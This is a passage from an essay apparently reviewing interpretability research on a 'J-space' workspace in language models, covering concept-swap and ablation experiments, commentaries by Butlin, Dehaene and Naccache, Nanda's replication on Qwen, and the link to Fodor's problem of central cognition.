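To test whether the model uses these contents, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but after the swap it answered "6".

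Across 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, swapping that step for a random alternative produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer did. If the "spider" vector had worked only because it contained a little of the answer, "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

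These results don't show that the J-space is special, since any representation of a spider might work just as well. To test this, the team built representations of the intermediate steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. They split each representation into its J-space component, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

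| What the team swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The remainder has some effect, but the last row shows that this effect nearly disappears when the team stops later layers from rewriting the concept into the J-space. So for these questions, most of the causal influence passes through a small part of the activation that researchers can identify in advance.

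A workspace should also let many processes use the same content. To test this, the team wrote prompts that apply different functions to one concept, such as prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap in each. When the swap replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 functions of countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength.

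A success rate of 40% to 53% is well below what a universal format would produce. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The success rate was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them inside it along directions that don't match any single token.

### Tasks that don't need the workspace

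In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so it evidently has another representation of the language that it uses for writing.

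The team found a similar split with line length. To continue a text with regular line breaks, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet continued such a text, number words were almost entirely absent from the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Sonnet was asked how long the lines were, the number appeared in the J-space and the same swap changed the answer. The number appeared even more often when Sonnet had to give its first letter, which requires a further step.

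Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the workspace as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text, extract an answer from a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions almost as well as before. Its analogies, summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps stored what the workspace would otherwise have held.

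On ordinary text, most predictions stayed the same. Those that changed often depended on something the passage implied but did not state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as between flexible and automatic processing. That fits the Spanish passage well but the exam questions less well, since people don't answer those automatically. The researchers suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found. They also admit that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

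### The parts that carry the contents

Gurnee and colleagues also examined attention heads, which Han and colleagues had left out. They looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and without mixing them up, and they call the best 1% in the middle layers broadcast heads.

Removing the broadcast heads disturbed the J-space. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But removing the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9% in a test where the team added a concept to the model's activations and asked what it noticed.

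MLPs in the middle layers also responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Their response to the directions that individual neurons write was no stronger than their response to random ones.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Patrick Butlin and colleagues (2026) find the evidence about heads inconclusive. The scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. A few heads that carried nearly all of it faithfully would be stronger evidence for one shared mechanism.

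### How much of a workspace it is

Butlin and his co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims. The weakest is that only some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they think the paper supports this strongly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what effects it has. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace in the traditional sense, which connects separate modules.

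Gurnee and colleagues don't fully make that last claim, and say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of encapsulated modules. So their result doesn't support Fodor's picture of the mind's outer parts, though it resembles a solution to his problem about the centre.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, call the finding a landmark. They also point out that the theory predicts special workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions over ordinary neurons that also carry other information. A neuron-by-neuron search for a model's central system could easily miss it, as with the mixed neurons in Saha and colleagues' networks.

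Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information seems to enter the brain's workspace. The Anthropic team responded by blending the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations reflected the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they settled close to one country or the other. This looks like competition between two readings of one word, but it doesn't show that unrelated ideas compete to enter the workspace in the same way.

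The writer Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that a workspace theory reduced to reportability is scientifically trivial. This may be a fair complaint about consciousness, but Fodor's question doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious.

A version of the complaint matters here because the team chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's output, so it would be unsurprising if changing them changed its answers. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point about how widely the vectors seem to be broadcast. The best reply is the Spanish passage, where the same swap changed some of the model's answers but not its continuation of the text. If the vectors simply had a strong effect on all output, the continuation should have changed too.

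### Replications

In the same set of commentaries, Neel Nanda reports an independent test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. His team reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and found weaker versions of several other results. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives a useful, approximate view of it.

Some of the evidence closest to reasoning did not replicate. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because the vectors for pairs like France and Paris differ by something like a general "capital city" direction, which would let the model answer without taking two steps. His team's experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, though he says that the team's mistakes or the model's weaker abilities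 could explain this. The main evidence that unspoken steps of reasoning pass through the J-space therefore still comes from Anthropic's models.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeats the tests on two models that apply the same layers several times. Both had contents that they could put into words, that researchers could steer, and that mattered only for some tasks. The two models differed in how researchers could access those contents. These results suggest that the workspace is not limited to one company's models or to the standard design, but that a method for reading it in one model may not work in another.

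Pranav Viswanath reports that content outside the J-space also has causal effects. When he injected only that part of a concept vector into Llama-70B, these effects appeared even though the model denied noticing anything. An explanation that covered only the J-space would miss them.

### What gets in

Applied to circuits, Fodor's argument implies that an isotropic process has no small set of stable parts. The J-space counts against this more directly than a single attention head does, because it provides wide access to concepts through a structure that researchers can find, measure and damage. A concept from almost any subject can take the same format, a small group of heads helps to carry it between positions, and later parts of the model can use it for purposes unrelated to how it arose.

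It is less clear that there is a general circuit. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, but the model could still have a separate circuit for each, all reading from the same place. Nanda similarly says that the J-lens finds a model's variables and not its algorithms.

His team came across a possible exception. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the J-space after ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from those tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The tokens may indicate that the sentence needs interpreting, which would reveal something about the model's procedure as well as its data. The result is preliminary,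 and removing the tokens, instead of pushing against them, had little effect.

There is little evidence on Quinean processes. A workspace that holds one or two unrelated ideas per layer can't hold a whole body of beliefs. If a model judges how well a claim fits with everything else it has learned, it must do most of that work outside the workspace and perhaps then put the result there. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space showed 21, then 42, then 49, so earlier contents can lead to later ones. Butlin and colleagues note that this doesn't make the influence holistic, though they expect holistic effects to be useful.

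The gap is largest for relevance, because Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Their experiment on line lengths shows that some selection takes place, since the same text led to a number appearing there under one question but not another. To study how this happens, researchers could run both questions on the same passage and trace which heads and neurons write the number in only one case. Attribution graphs would miss part of the mechanism because they hold the attention patterns fixed.

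Even that would be an easy case, since the question asks for the number directly. The two-step prompts also nearly name the missing concept, since only one familiar animal spins webs. Fodor's examples are harder because a question about the Sun doesn't mention fossils. A test closer to his examples would give a model problems whose solution depends on an idea from an unrelated field, record when that idea first appears in the J-space, and trace what caused it to appear.
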